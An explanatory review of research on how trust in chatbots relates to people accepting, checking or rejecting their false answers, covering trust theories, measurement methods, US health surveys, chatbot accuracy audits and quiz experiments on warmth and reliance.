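# Trust in chatbots and whether people accept, share or resist the false information they give

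## What do researchers mean by trust in a chatbot, and how do they measure its effect on belief?

A chatbot, or conversational agent, is software that answers people in natural language, by text or voice. Most current chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. People ask chatbots for facts and for advice on health, money, law and the news. Some of the answers are false, and false answers are usually worded as fluently as true ones.

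Researchers who study trust in chatbots look at whether people believe a chatbot's answers, act on them, pass them on, check them or reject them. Their work comes from fields that developed separately, including organisational psychology, information systems, communication research and the study of automation. These fields do not all mean the same thing by "trust", which explains some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

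### Belief, intention and reliance

Many later studies borrow a definition of trust from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, even without being able to monitor or control that party. They distinguished this willingness from the judgement that leads to it and the behaviour that follows it. The judgement is about the other party's ability, benevolence (whether they mean well by the person trusting them) and integrity (whether they hold to principles that person accepts). The behaviour is actual risk-taking, such as a manager handing an important account to a junior employee. Only handing over the account exposes the manager to a possible loss. In their model, a person takes the risk when their trust exceeds the danger they perceive in the situation,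 and otherwise holds back.

Harrison McKnight, an information systems researcher, carried this scheme over to websites and software. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar (2002), in *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce*, published questionnaires that separate trusting beliefs from trusting intentions. Trusting beliefs correspond to Mayer's trustworthiness and trusting intention to Mayer's trust, as McKnight and Choudhury (2006), in *Distrust and Trust in B2C E-Commerce*, explain. Applied to a chatbot, the sequence has three steps:

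- **Trusting belief** is the judgement that the agent is competent, honest and well-meaning.
- **Trust intention** is a stated willingness to depend on the agent.
- **Reliance** is what the person then does with an answer: adopting it, acting on it or leaving it unchecked.

A person can believe that a chatbot is knowledgeable and well-meaning (trusting belief) without being willing to act on what it says (trust intention), and neither always predicts what she does. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what she could use instead of table salt, and it suggests sodium bromide. Such advice is dangerous. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) mentions a patient who spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after acting on a chatbot's dietary suggestion. If the woman trusts the chatbot's knowledge and motives but refuses to follow its advice, her trusting belief is high and her trust intention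 low. She may instead tick "I would follow this advice" on a questionnaire, then mention the plan to a pharmacist who talks her out of it. Or she may think chatbots are unreliable and order the bromide anyway, because it is late and she has nobody else to ask. A survey of her trust would then wrongly predict her behaviour. Mayer and colleagues made a similar point about workplaces, where people may cooperate with someone they do not trust because they lack alternatives.

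Her belief about bromide is separate from her belief about the chatbot. She might trust the chatbot in general but doubt this claim because she remembers something from chemistry lessons. Researchers may use "belief" to mean either one, so it helps to check which a given study measured.

Researchers disagree about whether people can trust a machine. Mayer's definition covers only a party that the truster sees as acting with a will of its own. In *Trust in Technology*, McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) addressed the objection that people trust only other people, because technology cannot wish anyone well or ill. They replied that a pilot in bad visibility trusts the radar and still depends on it, even though it has no such intentions. For software, they replaced ability, benevolence and integrity with functionality, helpfulness and reliability. By helpfulness they meant little more than adequate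 help features, such as a help menu.

Chatbots fit neither list neatly, since they are software but talk as though they cared. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested an eleven-item scale built on Mayer's three dimensions and found that ratings of an AI system's benevolence and integrity correlated at .966. Because the two were nearly indistinguishable, the researchers merged them into one "human-like trust" score, alongside a second score for functionality. At least in that sample, people seem to judge whether an AI works separately from whether it is decent, but they don't seem to distinguish its kindness from its honesty.

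Jaidka and Cai define trust in a chatbot as willingness to accept and act on its outputs without checking them independently. They call trust calibrated when that willingness matches how accurate and checkable the outputs are. Too much trust leads to overreliance, where users accept wrong answers, and too little leads to underreliance, where they reject right ones. A user can also reach the right level by luck, for instance by trusting a fairly accurate chatbot because it is polite. That user would have no warning if the chatbot became less accurate but stayed polite.

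Calibration also depends on the task. Mayer and colleagues argued that the question "Do you trust them?" must also specify "trust them to do what?" A chatbot may be good at rewriting letters but unreliable on drug doses, so no single level of trust suits both tasks.

### Where a chatbot's falsehoods come from

For most of this research, misinformation means false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A chatbot can give people misinformation in several ways.

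The model can make something up, which researchers call hallucination. Jaidka and Cai give examples of invented medical references and invented legal citations, some of which lawyers or litigants filed in court. They partly blame standard evaluations that reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty.

A chatbot that searches the web can also repeat a falsehood it has retrieved, or choose the wrong answer when sources conflict. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gives the example of which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The most recent statistics put Colombia second, but a Wikipedia entry ranks Venezuela higher, and chatbots tend to make mistakes when sources conflict like this.

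Finally, whoever controls the chatbot can plant a falsehood by training the model on it or by writing it into the hidden instructions that operators attach to conversations.

A false answer looks the same to the user whether the chatbot invented it, retrieved it from a bad source, or repeated something planted. Mayer's distinction between ability and integrity explains why the cause still matters. Invention and bad retrieval are failures of ability, so how often the chatbot has been right gives the user some guidance. A planted falsehood is a failure of integrity by a person or company the user may not have in mind. Someone who has found a chatbot accurate on a hundred recipes has learned very little about its operator's honesty. Experiments often blur this difference because the researchers choose which false answer participants will see.

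### Four theories of why people believe an agent

The oldest of the theories, *source credibility*, goes back to studies of persuasion at Yale in the early 1950s. It holds that people believe a source to the extent that they think it knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness). They seldom analyze expertise carefully, and Jaidka and Cai note that they rely on quick cues such as a confident tone or a professional design. On this theory, people believe a trusted chatbot's false answer about as much as its true ones until they discover the error. They then believe its later answers less, including correct ones, but a user who never discovers the error about Colombia has no reason to trust the chatbot any less.

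The idea that people treat *computers as social actors* comes from experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) starts earlier, with ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple pattern-matching to turn users' statements back into questions. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, knew how limited the program was but still asked to be left alone with it. In Nass's experiments, people were polite to computers and answered a computer's "disclosures" with their own. Even experienced users who deny treating machines as human respond in such ways. If this is right, a chatbot's manners affect how much people trust it whether or not its answers are accurate, and people should forgive some of a pleasant chatbot's errors as they would a pleasant acquaintance's. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar finding, that users forgave errors more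 readily when the chatbot seemed more human.

The *machine heuristic*, a term from the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar, is the mental shortcut of assuming that something is objective, precise and free of motives because a machine produced it. A user who takes this shortcut should accept a false answer most readily where objectivity seems to matter, as with figures and dates, but should react badly to a visible mistake, since they expect machines not to make them. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) cites evidence for both predictions. In some studies, people gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice when predicting numbers. In others, they stopped using an algorithm after watching it fail, even though it still outperformed the human alternative. The machine heuristic therefore implies that users will abandon a chatbot once they catch an error, whereas the social-actor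 theory implies that they will be lenient. Both could be true for different users or for differently designed chatbots.

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues use the term *epistemic vigilance* for the way people check what others tell them. People judge whether the source is competent and honest, and they compare the content with what they already know. Trust relaxes the first check but leaves the second in place. Users who trust a chatbot should therefore reject its false answers on topics they know something about and accept them on topics they know nothing about, which are presumably the topics where people most want a chatbot's help. The check on the source may also work less well for chatbots than for people. A person who is guessing may hesitate, and one who is lying may have a visible motive, but a chatbot can sound equally confident whether its answer is right or wrong.

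### How studies measure trust and belief

*Trust scales* are questionnaires on which people rate how far they agree with a set of statements. Yazan and colleagues used four statements, including "AI chatbots are reliable" and "AI chatbots have integrity", adapted from older scales for trust in automation. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reproduces twelve statements, including both "I can trust the system" and "The system is deceptive".

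Combining trust items with reversed distrust items in one score is risky because it blends two attitudes. McKnight and Choudhury had 405 students rate a legal advice website and found that trusting and distrusting beliefs correlated at −.68. That is a strong relation but well short of a perfect negative correlation, and the two kinds of belief predicted different things.

Scales also differ in breadth. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) uses an eight-item measure that ranges from factual accuracy to the confidential handling of personal data, so a user who worries about privacy could score low while believing every fact the chatbot supplies. Pyae, by contrast, surveyed 153 frequent users with one statement about trust ("I generally trust the chatbot's answers") and one about checking ("Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it"). The correlation between the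 two was only .01, but single items are noisy, and noise tends to shrink correlations. When Pyae dropped five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation was −.12, still too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. This counts against a strong link between trust and checking, but a weak one is still possible.

Better scales exist, such as the three-item version of the automation scale described in *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments. Its scores shift when researchers vary how trustworthy a system is, and they predict whether people intend to rely on it. The review adds that a high or low score cannot by itself show that a person has good judgement. People's answers can also depend on when they are asked. Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the task, so the answers may partly reflect how the chatbot had just performed.

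*Belief ratings before and after* most directly measure what a chatbot does to belief. Participants rate how likely a claim is to be true, say from 0 to 100, then read or talk with the chatbot, then rate the claim again. The change counts as the chatbot's effect if a comparison group without the chatbot changed less. But the first rating draws attention to the claim and may reveal the study's purpose, and a second rating a few minutes later cannot show whether the new belief lasts.

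*Agreement with a wrong answer* counts how often a participant's final choice matches the chatbot's false one. This is a kind of behavior, so measuring it does not depend on people understanding their own attitudes. However, some participants would have chosen the same wrong answer unaided, especially if the falsehood is popular, so the raw count overstates the chatbot's influence unless the researchers know how often people choose that answer without the chatbot. A quiz answer also puts little at risk, and risk was central to Mayer's definition.

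*Logged checking* uses records of what people did instead of their recollections. Yazan and colleagues, for example, used a browser extension to record which pages participants opened. Mayer and colleagues had asked for this kind of evidence. They wanted risk-taking measured as actual behaviour, with monitoring scored in reverse so that more checking counts as less reliance. But an open tab does not show that anyone read the page, or why they opened it. Some people habitually check answers, whatever they think of the chatbot, and the log does not record when someone tests an answer against memory.

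*Intentions to follow or share* are the easiest measure to collect and the furthest from actual behaviour. Among McKnight and Choudhury's students, trusting intention correlated at .63 with willingness to follow the site's legal advice, so the two shared about 40 per cent of their variance. The correlation with willingness to buy from the site was only .34. The students reported their trusting intention and their willingness on the same questionnaire, which tends to inflate correlations, and the study did not track whether anyone took the advice. Questions about sharing have the same weakness, because people who tell a researcher they would probably pass a claim on may not do so.

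### Why a test needs true answers as well as false ones

Imagine three people who each receive ten true answers and ten false ones from a chatbot.

| User | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Sceptical | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Discerning | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 |

Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The simplest score for it is *T* − *F*, the share of true answers that a person accepts minus the share of false ones. (Some researchers prefer a version from signal detection theory, *d′* = *z*(*T*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. It gives the discerning user about 1.8 and the other two zero.)

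An experiment with only false answers could not distinguish sceptical users from discerning ones, since both accept three out of ten. It would also make any measure that increases suspicion of all answers look better than it is. A disclaimer that turned credulous users into sceptical ones would cut their acceptance of false answers from 90 to 30 per cent, but it would reduce their acceptance of true answers by just as much.

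If people who trust a chatbot more accept more of its false answers, that alone does not show that trust has harmed their judgement, because they may accept more of its true answers too. To show harm, an experiment would have to increase some people's trust in the chatbot and find a lower *T* − *F* among them than among the others.

The proportion of false answers also matters. Yazan and colleagues made half of the chatbot's answers wrong, which gives plenty of data on both kinds of error. But a participant who notices how often the chatbot is wrong has good reason to doubt its other answers, and that caution may not carry over to a chatbot that is wrong one time in twenty. A user who accepts everything the second chatbot says is right 95 per cent of the time. Accepting everything may be sensible for trivia but unwise for food and medicine. *T* − *F* does not reflect this difference, because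 it gives a wrong fact about plants the same weight as a wrong substitute for salt.

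## How much do people trust chatbots, and how often are the answers false?

In June 2026, 51% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, that they use chatbots. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. Use may have grown more than these figures suggest, because the earlier question also counted people who had tried a chatbot only once.

Health is a common reason for using chatbots. KFF (2026), a US health policy research group, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Another 31% used them "occasionally", which would bring the total to about six in ten. Estimates of this total depend heavily on how the question is asked. A month later, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*,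 put it at 34%. In their survey, also for Pew, they first asked whether people used chatbots at all and put the health questions only to those who said yes, so they may have missed people who rarely use one. KFF's figures for monthly use are a better guide to the trend because KFF asked the same question both times.

The numbers are harder to establish outside the United States, but *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical journal editorial, cites OpenAI's figure that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

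### Trust and confidence

In late February and early March 2026, KFF (2026) asked 1,343 adults how far they trusted AI tools to provide reliable health information. Among people who had used AI for advice on their physical health in the past year, 69% trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount", compared with 18% of those who had not. For mental health, the shares were 62% and 16%. Only 29% of adults had used AI for physical health advice, which implies that about a third of all adults trust it for health information.

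People who already trust chatbots are more likely to try them, so the gap in trust between users and non-users does not show that using a chatbot makes people trust it. Not all users trust chatbots, and KFF reported in a summary of the poll that 31% of those who had used AI for physical health did not trust it to give reliable health information.

Most users seem to trust chatbots moderately. For Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025 and asked them to rate the sources they used. Of those who got health information from doctors and other providers, 65% called it extremely or very accurate, compared with 18% of those who got it from chatbots. Another 23% of chatbot users called the information "not too" or "not at all" accurate, but a majority called it somewhat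 accurate. Someone who gave that middle rating could easily tell KFF that they trust chatbots "a fair amount". Similarly, KFF found that 92% of people who used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied.

KFF's May poll also asked people whether they were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. 56% were confident, including only 14% who were very confident, and 44% were not (KFF, 2026). Among those who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident, compared with 51% of the rest. In 2024, KFF found that 56% were *not* confident, but that question covered chatbot information in general, without mentioning health, so the two polls don't strictly show that confidence has risen.

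Confidence in judging information is different from trust in its source. In the May poll, more people were confident about judging health information from social media (61%) than from chatbots (56%), yet only 7% of the people in Pew's survey who got health information from social media rated it highly accurate. People can feel sure of spotting falsehoods in a source they think contains many. Confidence is also different from the ability to tell true answers from false ones, which KFF did not test.

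### What changes when only the named source changes

Trust measured in polls reflects both a chatbot's reputation and the quality of the answers people have received from it. An experiment can separate the two by showing everyone the same advice and changing only the name attached to it.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, did this with 1,502 US adults in July 2025. They told participants that the advice came from a licensed nurse answering through a patient portal, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. Each participant read three conversations in which a fictional person asked for advice, one about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, one about whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and one about freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The first two rows below average the results from the cholesterol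 and chest-discomfort conversations. Participants rated the source itself after reading all three conversations.

| Average rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is credible (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should take the advice (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Source is competent (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Source is benevolent (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

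The human nurse scored higher than both AI sources on every measure, and calling the AI a nurse made no reliable difference on any of them. People rated the AI somewhat less credible than the human, by 8–10% of the scale's range, but were nearly as willing to say the patient should take its advice, with a gap of about 5%. These were opinions about a fictional patient, so participants were not risking their own health. Landrum and colleagues also excluded anyone who could not correctly name the source. In ordinary life people may pay less attention to where advice comes from, in which case the label would matter even less.

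The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants saw advice that fitted common expectations, such as cutting saturated fat or going straight to the emergency room. Others saw advice that was accurate but surprising, such as eating full-fat dairy while cutting carbohydrates, or treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower on credibility, and the penalty was larger for chest pain (0.48) than for cholesterol (0.20). The penalty did not differ reliably between the nurse and the AI sources. This is the second check in Sperber's account of epistemic vigilance, in which people compare a claim with what they already believe. The check can lead people to doubt a true answer that surprises them or accept a false one that fits their expectations. Landrum and colleagues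 used only accurate advice, so their experiment cannot show how many people would have accepted a plausible falsehood.

An earlier German experiment had a similar result. In February 2024, researchers showed 1,059 adults a correct explanation of nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a chatbot called ChatAI or to a human scientist. On seven-point scales, participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 versus 5.11) and the explanation as more credible when it was attributed to the scientist (5.38 versus 4.96). The researchers had expected the opposite, based on the machine heuristic. Participants also judged the scientist to be more objective, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in trustworthiness and all of the gap in credibility.

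That is some evidence against the machine heuristic, at least for tasks that involve explaining and recommending rather than calculating. But neither experiment found outright distrust, since the AI sources' average ratings for trustworthiness, competence and benevolence were all above the midpoint of their scales.

People who are sceptical of medicine lean the opposite way from these averages. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with statements such as "home remedies are often better than those prescribed by a doctor". More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent (*r* = .18), though not ChatGPT (*r* = −.04), and rated the human nurse as less benevolent (*r* = −.13). These are weak correlations from an exploratory analysis. If they hold up, some of the people most willing to believe a medical chatbot are also the least inclined to check its advice with a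 doctor.

### Why people use a source they rate below a human

In experiments like these, people judge a source, but in everyday life they choose among whatever sources are available. A nurse may be more credible than ChatGPT but unavailable at eleven at night. In KFF's March poll, 65% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was wanting quick or immediate information. Only 18% said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as a provider's, although 65% counted this as at least a minor reason. In Pew's October survey, 48% of those who got health information from chatbots called it highly convenient, while 18% called it highly accurate.

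Some people use AI for health information because they have trouble seeing a health care provider. Of the users under 30 surveyed by KFF, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Of those with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited the cost of seeing a provider. Like the employees Mayer describes, who cooperate because they lack alternatives, these people may use a chatbot without trusting it.

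Others have a doctor but don't think the problem is worth a visit. PBS quotes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and doesn't have time for a visit "if it's something that I feel is minor". Skipping the visit is reasonable if the problem is minor, but the user has to judge that before getting any expert help. 15% of adults told Kikuchi and colleagues that they use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor.

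Many people also use chatbots alongside doctors. In KFF's March poll, 41% of AI health users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Later, 58% of those who asked about physical health and 42% of those who asked about mental health followed up with one. These patients didn't necessarily check the chatbot's answer, since they may have gone for treatment without mentioning it. But people who plan to see a doctor anyway take less risk when they use a source they only half trust.

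### How often the answers are wrong

Whether moderate trust is too much depends on how often chatbots are wrong. For an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions each in February 2025. Ten questions were on cancer, ten on vaccines, ten on stem cells, ten on nutrition and ten on athletic performance. Two experts rated the answers. HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, with 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

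BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without professional guidance. The raters considered accuracy, completeness, and whether the answer gave unscientific claims equal standing with scientific ones. An answer containing only true statements could therefore still count as problematic because it left out a warning.

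Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were responses to open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They refused only two of 250 questions and stated nearly everything confidently, so their tone would not have helped a user tell good answers from bad ones.

It would be a mistake to conclude that half of all chatbot health answers are problematic. Tiller and colleagues chose topics where misinformation is common and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, and they acknowledged that it may have overstated how common problematic answers are. An everyday rate depends on what people actually ask:

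everyday rate = (share of hard questions × error rate on them) + (share of ordinary questions × error rate on them)

How often chatbots give problematic answers in everyday use depends on how many real questions resemble those in the audit. Suppose they give problematic answers to 50% of questions like the audit's and 5% of ordinary ones. If one real question in ten is like the audit's, the everyday rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5%, or 9.5%. If half are, it is 27.5%. Only the 50% comes from the audit, and the 5% and both mixtures are invented. Real users do ask loaded questions, sometimes without realising it, so the share of such questions isn't zero.

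The audit is also out of date. According to PsyPost, the versions tested were Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. Developers have since replaced all of them with much more capable models, so 49.6% is a poor estimate of how today's chatbots would do, even on the same questions.

Newer audits use more ordinary questions, but they still don't establish how often the answers are false. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026) covers 290 answers from five chatbots to questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. The answers were broadly useful, but all five chatbots produced some potentially harmful content. Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, took 11 queries about a wrist injury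 from Google search data and put them to newer models, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They criticized the answers' transparency and readability, but an answer can be hard to read and still be correct. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, warn that the quality scores they used do not establish factual accuracy.

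Error rates on health questions don't show how often chatbots get news wrong, either. A chatbot can draw on years of published research to answer a question about nutrition, but for this morning's events it depends on the reports it can find and on whether they are right. In February 2026, 13% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they used chatbots to get news.

An error rate for everyday use would also count dangerous errors the same as trivial ones. The editorial on AI health advice describes an evaluation of four major chatbots in which some answers recommended water for infants or left out emergency precautions about miscarriage. KFF's trust question asked about health information in general, so its 69% figure cannot show whether users are more careful with questions like these.

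## Does higher trust make people accept false answers?

To answer this, researchers need to know both how much a person trusts chatbots and what that person did with a particular false answer. Yazan and colleagues collected both. They recruited 231 people online and kept 199, after removing those who failed more than half of the attention checks or showed no sign of trying. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. Participants could ask it follow-up questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source, while a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

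The researchers needed questions that a chatbot would plausibly get wrong. They planned to take them from a public collection of questions that earlier models had answered badly, but newer models got most of these right. The researchers kept one and wrote five of their own, on which sources conflict or in which a detail of the wording matters. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century. The chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is neither a single animal nor a man-eater. For each question, the researchers used the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's false answer.

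After the six questions, participants rated their trust in chatbots in general on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.43, slightly below the midpoint. The standard deviation was 1.15, so "one standard deviation more trust" means 1.15 points higher on the scale.

Yazan and colleagues report their results as changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 0.71 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds. A person who accepts a false answer one time in three (odds of 1 to 2) would then accept one about half the time (odds of 1 to 1).

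| Outcome | Change in log-odds per standard deviation of trust | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the chatbot when it is wrong | +0.71 | 2.0 |
| Answers correctly when the chatbot is right | +0.54 | 1.7 |
| Answers correctly when the chatbot is wrong | −0.37 | 0.7 |
| Answers correctly, all questions together | +0.06 (not significant) | 1.1 |
| Opens a non-AI website | −2.72 | 0.07 |
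| Opens another AI source | −1.18 | 0.3 |
| Sends the chatbot a message | +0.99 | 2.7 |

Participants who trusted chatbots more were much more likely to accept a false answer, but they were also more likely to accept a true one. Across all six questions, trust made no detectable difference to accuracy.

Yazan and colleagues do not convert these odds into percentages, but the percentages follow from the models' coefficients and intercepts. The intercepts describe a typical participant using the neutral version of the chatbot. With average trust, this participant accepts about 75% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones. With one standard deviation more trust, the figures are 84% and 53%. The discernment score *T* − *F* falls from 0.40 to 0.31, but this may not mean worse judgement, because the shifts in log-odds, 0.54 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones, differ by less than the standard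 error of either (0.19). Trusting participants may have accepted more of both kinds of answer, and the score may have fallen because acceptance of right answers had less room to rise.

Participants' ratings of how hard each question was for the chatbot predicted their agreement with its answers better than their general trust in chatbots did. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived difficulty lowered the log-odds of agreeing by 1.83, while whether the answer was correct changed the log-odds by only 1.12. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its true answers as well as its false ones.

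Participants who felt more familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot's false answers more often (+0.42), the opposite of what epistemic vigilance would predict. This is weak evidence against the theory, because almost nobody claimed to know these topics well (average familiarity was about 2 out of 7). Slight familiarity with elephants and mirrors may be just enough to make the famous wrong answer sound right.

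### Trust and checking

Of the 199 participants, 82 checked every answer by opening at least one non-AI website, 63 checked none, and 54 checked some. People were about as likely to check wrong answers as right ones (a change of 0.02 in the log-odds), so they were not spotting suspicious answers and looking those up.

Higher trust went with much less checking. The coefficient of −2.72 describes how the odds of checking would change for one person with a given checking habit, but those habits varied enormously. A standard approximation for the average effect across people divides the coefficient by √(1 + 0.346σ²), where σ² is the variance between people, here 28.5. That gives about −0.8, so the odds of checking fall by somewhat more than half. The same correction reduces the effect on agreement with false answers from 0.71 to about 0.5.

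This still conflicts with Pyae's survey, which found almost no correlation between trusting a chatbot and double-checking its answers. Pyae argues that researchers developed their ideas about trust and checking by studying systems that give one recommendation, which the user accepts or overrides, whereas chatbot users rephrase questions, refine the replies and combine parts of several answers. Yazan and colleagues used a multiple-choice quiz, which is closer to those earlier systems, so the link they found may be weaker in everyday use.

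The two studies may also have measured different things. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, trusting participants opened fewer outside sources but sent the chatbot more messages. Someone who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" might truthfully tell Pyae that they double-check its answers, but asking won't catch a mistake if the chatbot repeats it.

The data offer little support for the idea that trusting people accept more false answers because they check less. Participants who opened more non-AI websites were no more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. One likely reason is that the researchers had taken the false answers from search results, so a participant who looked for confirmation of the mosquito answer could easily find it. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that people treated one agreeing page as enough. On questions where the web gives a clearer answer, failing to check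 would presumably reduce accuracy more.

People who consulted other AI sources were more accurate. But a given participant did no better on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual, so people who use several chatbots may be better at this kind of quiz for some other reason.

### A warmer chatbot

Yazan and colleagues also randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm one opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. The researchers had it rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers, so the two were otherwise the same.

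Participants agreed with false answers more often when the chatbot was warm. The log-odds of agreeing rose by 0.72 (*p* = .030), which would raise a typical participant's acceptance rate from about 35% to about 53%. This increase is as large as the difference associated with one standard deviation of trust. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the chatbot clearly caused the increase.

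The researchers stress that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large (+0.66, *p* = .057) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Because the two estimates are so similar, there is no good reason to think that warmth works specifically on falsehoods. It seems more likely that people agreed with the friendlier chatbot more often whether it was right or wrong. Warmth also did not significantly lower accuracy when the chatbot was wrong (−0.29, *p* = .347).

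Warmth also seems to have increased agreement in a way that the trust questionnaire didn't measure. The estimate of 0.72 compares people with the same trust score, so those with the warm chatbot agreed more without reporting more trust in chatbots. When asked how they had decided what to believe, only seven of the 199 mentioned the chatbot's manner, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. One complained that it was often wrong despite being so cheerful.

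### When more trust pays

Trust helps when the chatbot is right and hurts when it is wrong, so there should be a break-even point. Yazan and colleagues' coefficients allow a rough estimate of it, though they did not calculate it themselves.

When the chatbot is right, one standard deviation more trust raises a typical participant's accuracy from about 75% to 84%, a gain of 8.7 percentage points before rounding. When it is wrong, accuracy falls from about 15% to 11%, a loss of 4.1 points. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, more trust improves accuracy overall when

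*p* × 8.7 > (1 − *p*) × 4.1

which is true when *p* is above about 32%. If each correct answer lost costs ten times as much as each one gained is worth, 4.1 becomes 41 and the threshold rises to about 82%.

The threshold for a source to be worth trusting more is as low as 32% because participants had little to lose by accepting a false answer. When the chatbot was wrong, a typical participant with average trust was right only 15% of the time, and many who rejected its false answer chose another wrong option.

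All wrong options in a quiz are equally bad, but a chatbot's false health advice may be far worse than what the person would have done without it. Someone who rejects advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide will probably keep using table salt, which is much safer. In such cases, the loss should be measured as the increase in false answers accepted, from about 35% to 53% (17.3 points), which gives higher thresholds.

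| What counts as a loss | Loss and gain matter equally | Loss matters ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer lost | 32% | 82% |
| A false answer accepted | 67% | 95% |

A chatbot that is right nine times in ten is above every threshold except the last. A typical participant would do better by trusting it more for trivia, but less for advice where accepting a falsehood does ten times as much harm as accepting a truth does good.

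These figures are only illustrative. The 75% alone has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 93%, because six questions are too few to show what a typical question is like. The calculation also assumes that trust caused the difference between more and less trusting people.

### Which way does the causation run?

Yazan and colleagues did not randomise trust, and they measured it after the quiz. Catching the chatbot in a mistake may therefore have lowered people's trust, which would mean that rejecting false answers reduced trust, rather than trust leading people to accept them. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so participants had many chances to notice mistakes. One participant explained their distrust by writing that the chatbots "were mostly wrong".

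Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found the same association with a different task. Their participants worked on seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

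In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT, which was set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone solved 45.8%. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Some would have made the same mistake unaided, but people were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the false answers caused the fall from 45.8% to 31.5%.

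Shaw and Nave found that one standard deviation more trust in AI multiplied the odds of consulting the chatbot by 1.64 and, among people who consulted it, the odds of following a wrong answer by 3.47. Trust may therefore affect both whether people ask a chatbot and whether they believe its reply. Yazan and colleagues could observe only whether people believed the reply, because their participants saw the chatbot's answer whether they asked or not.

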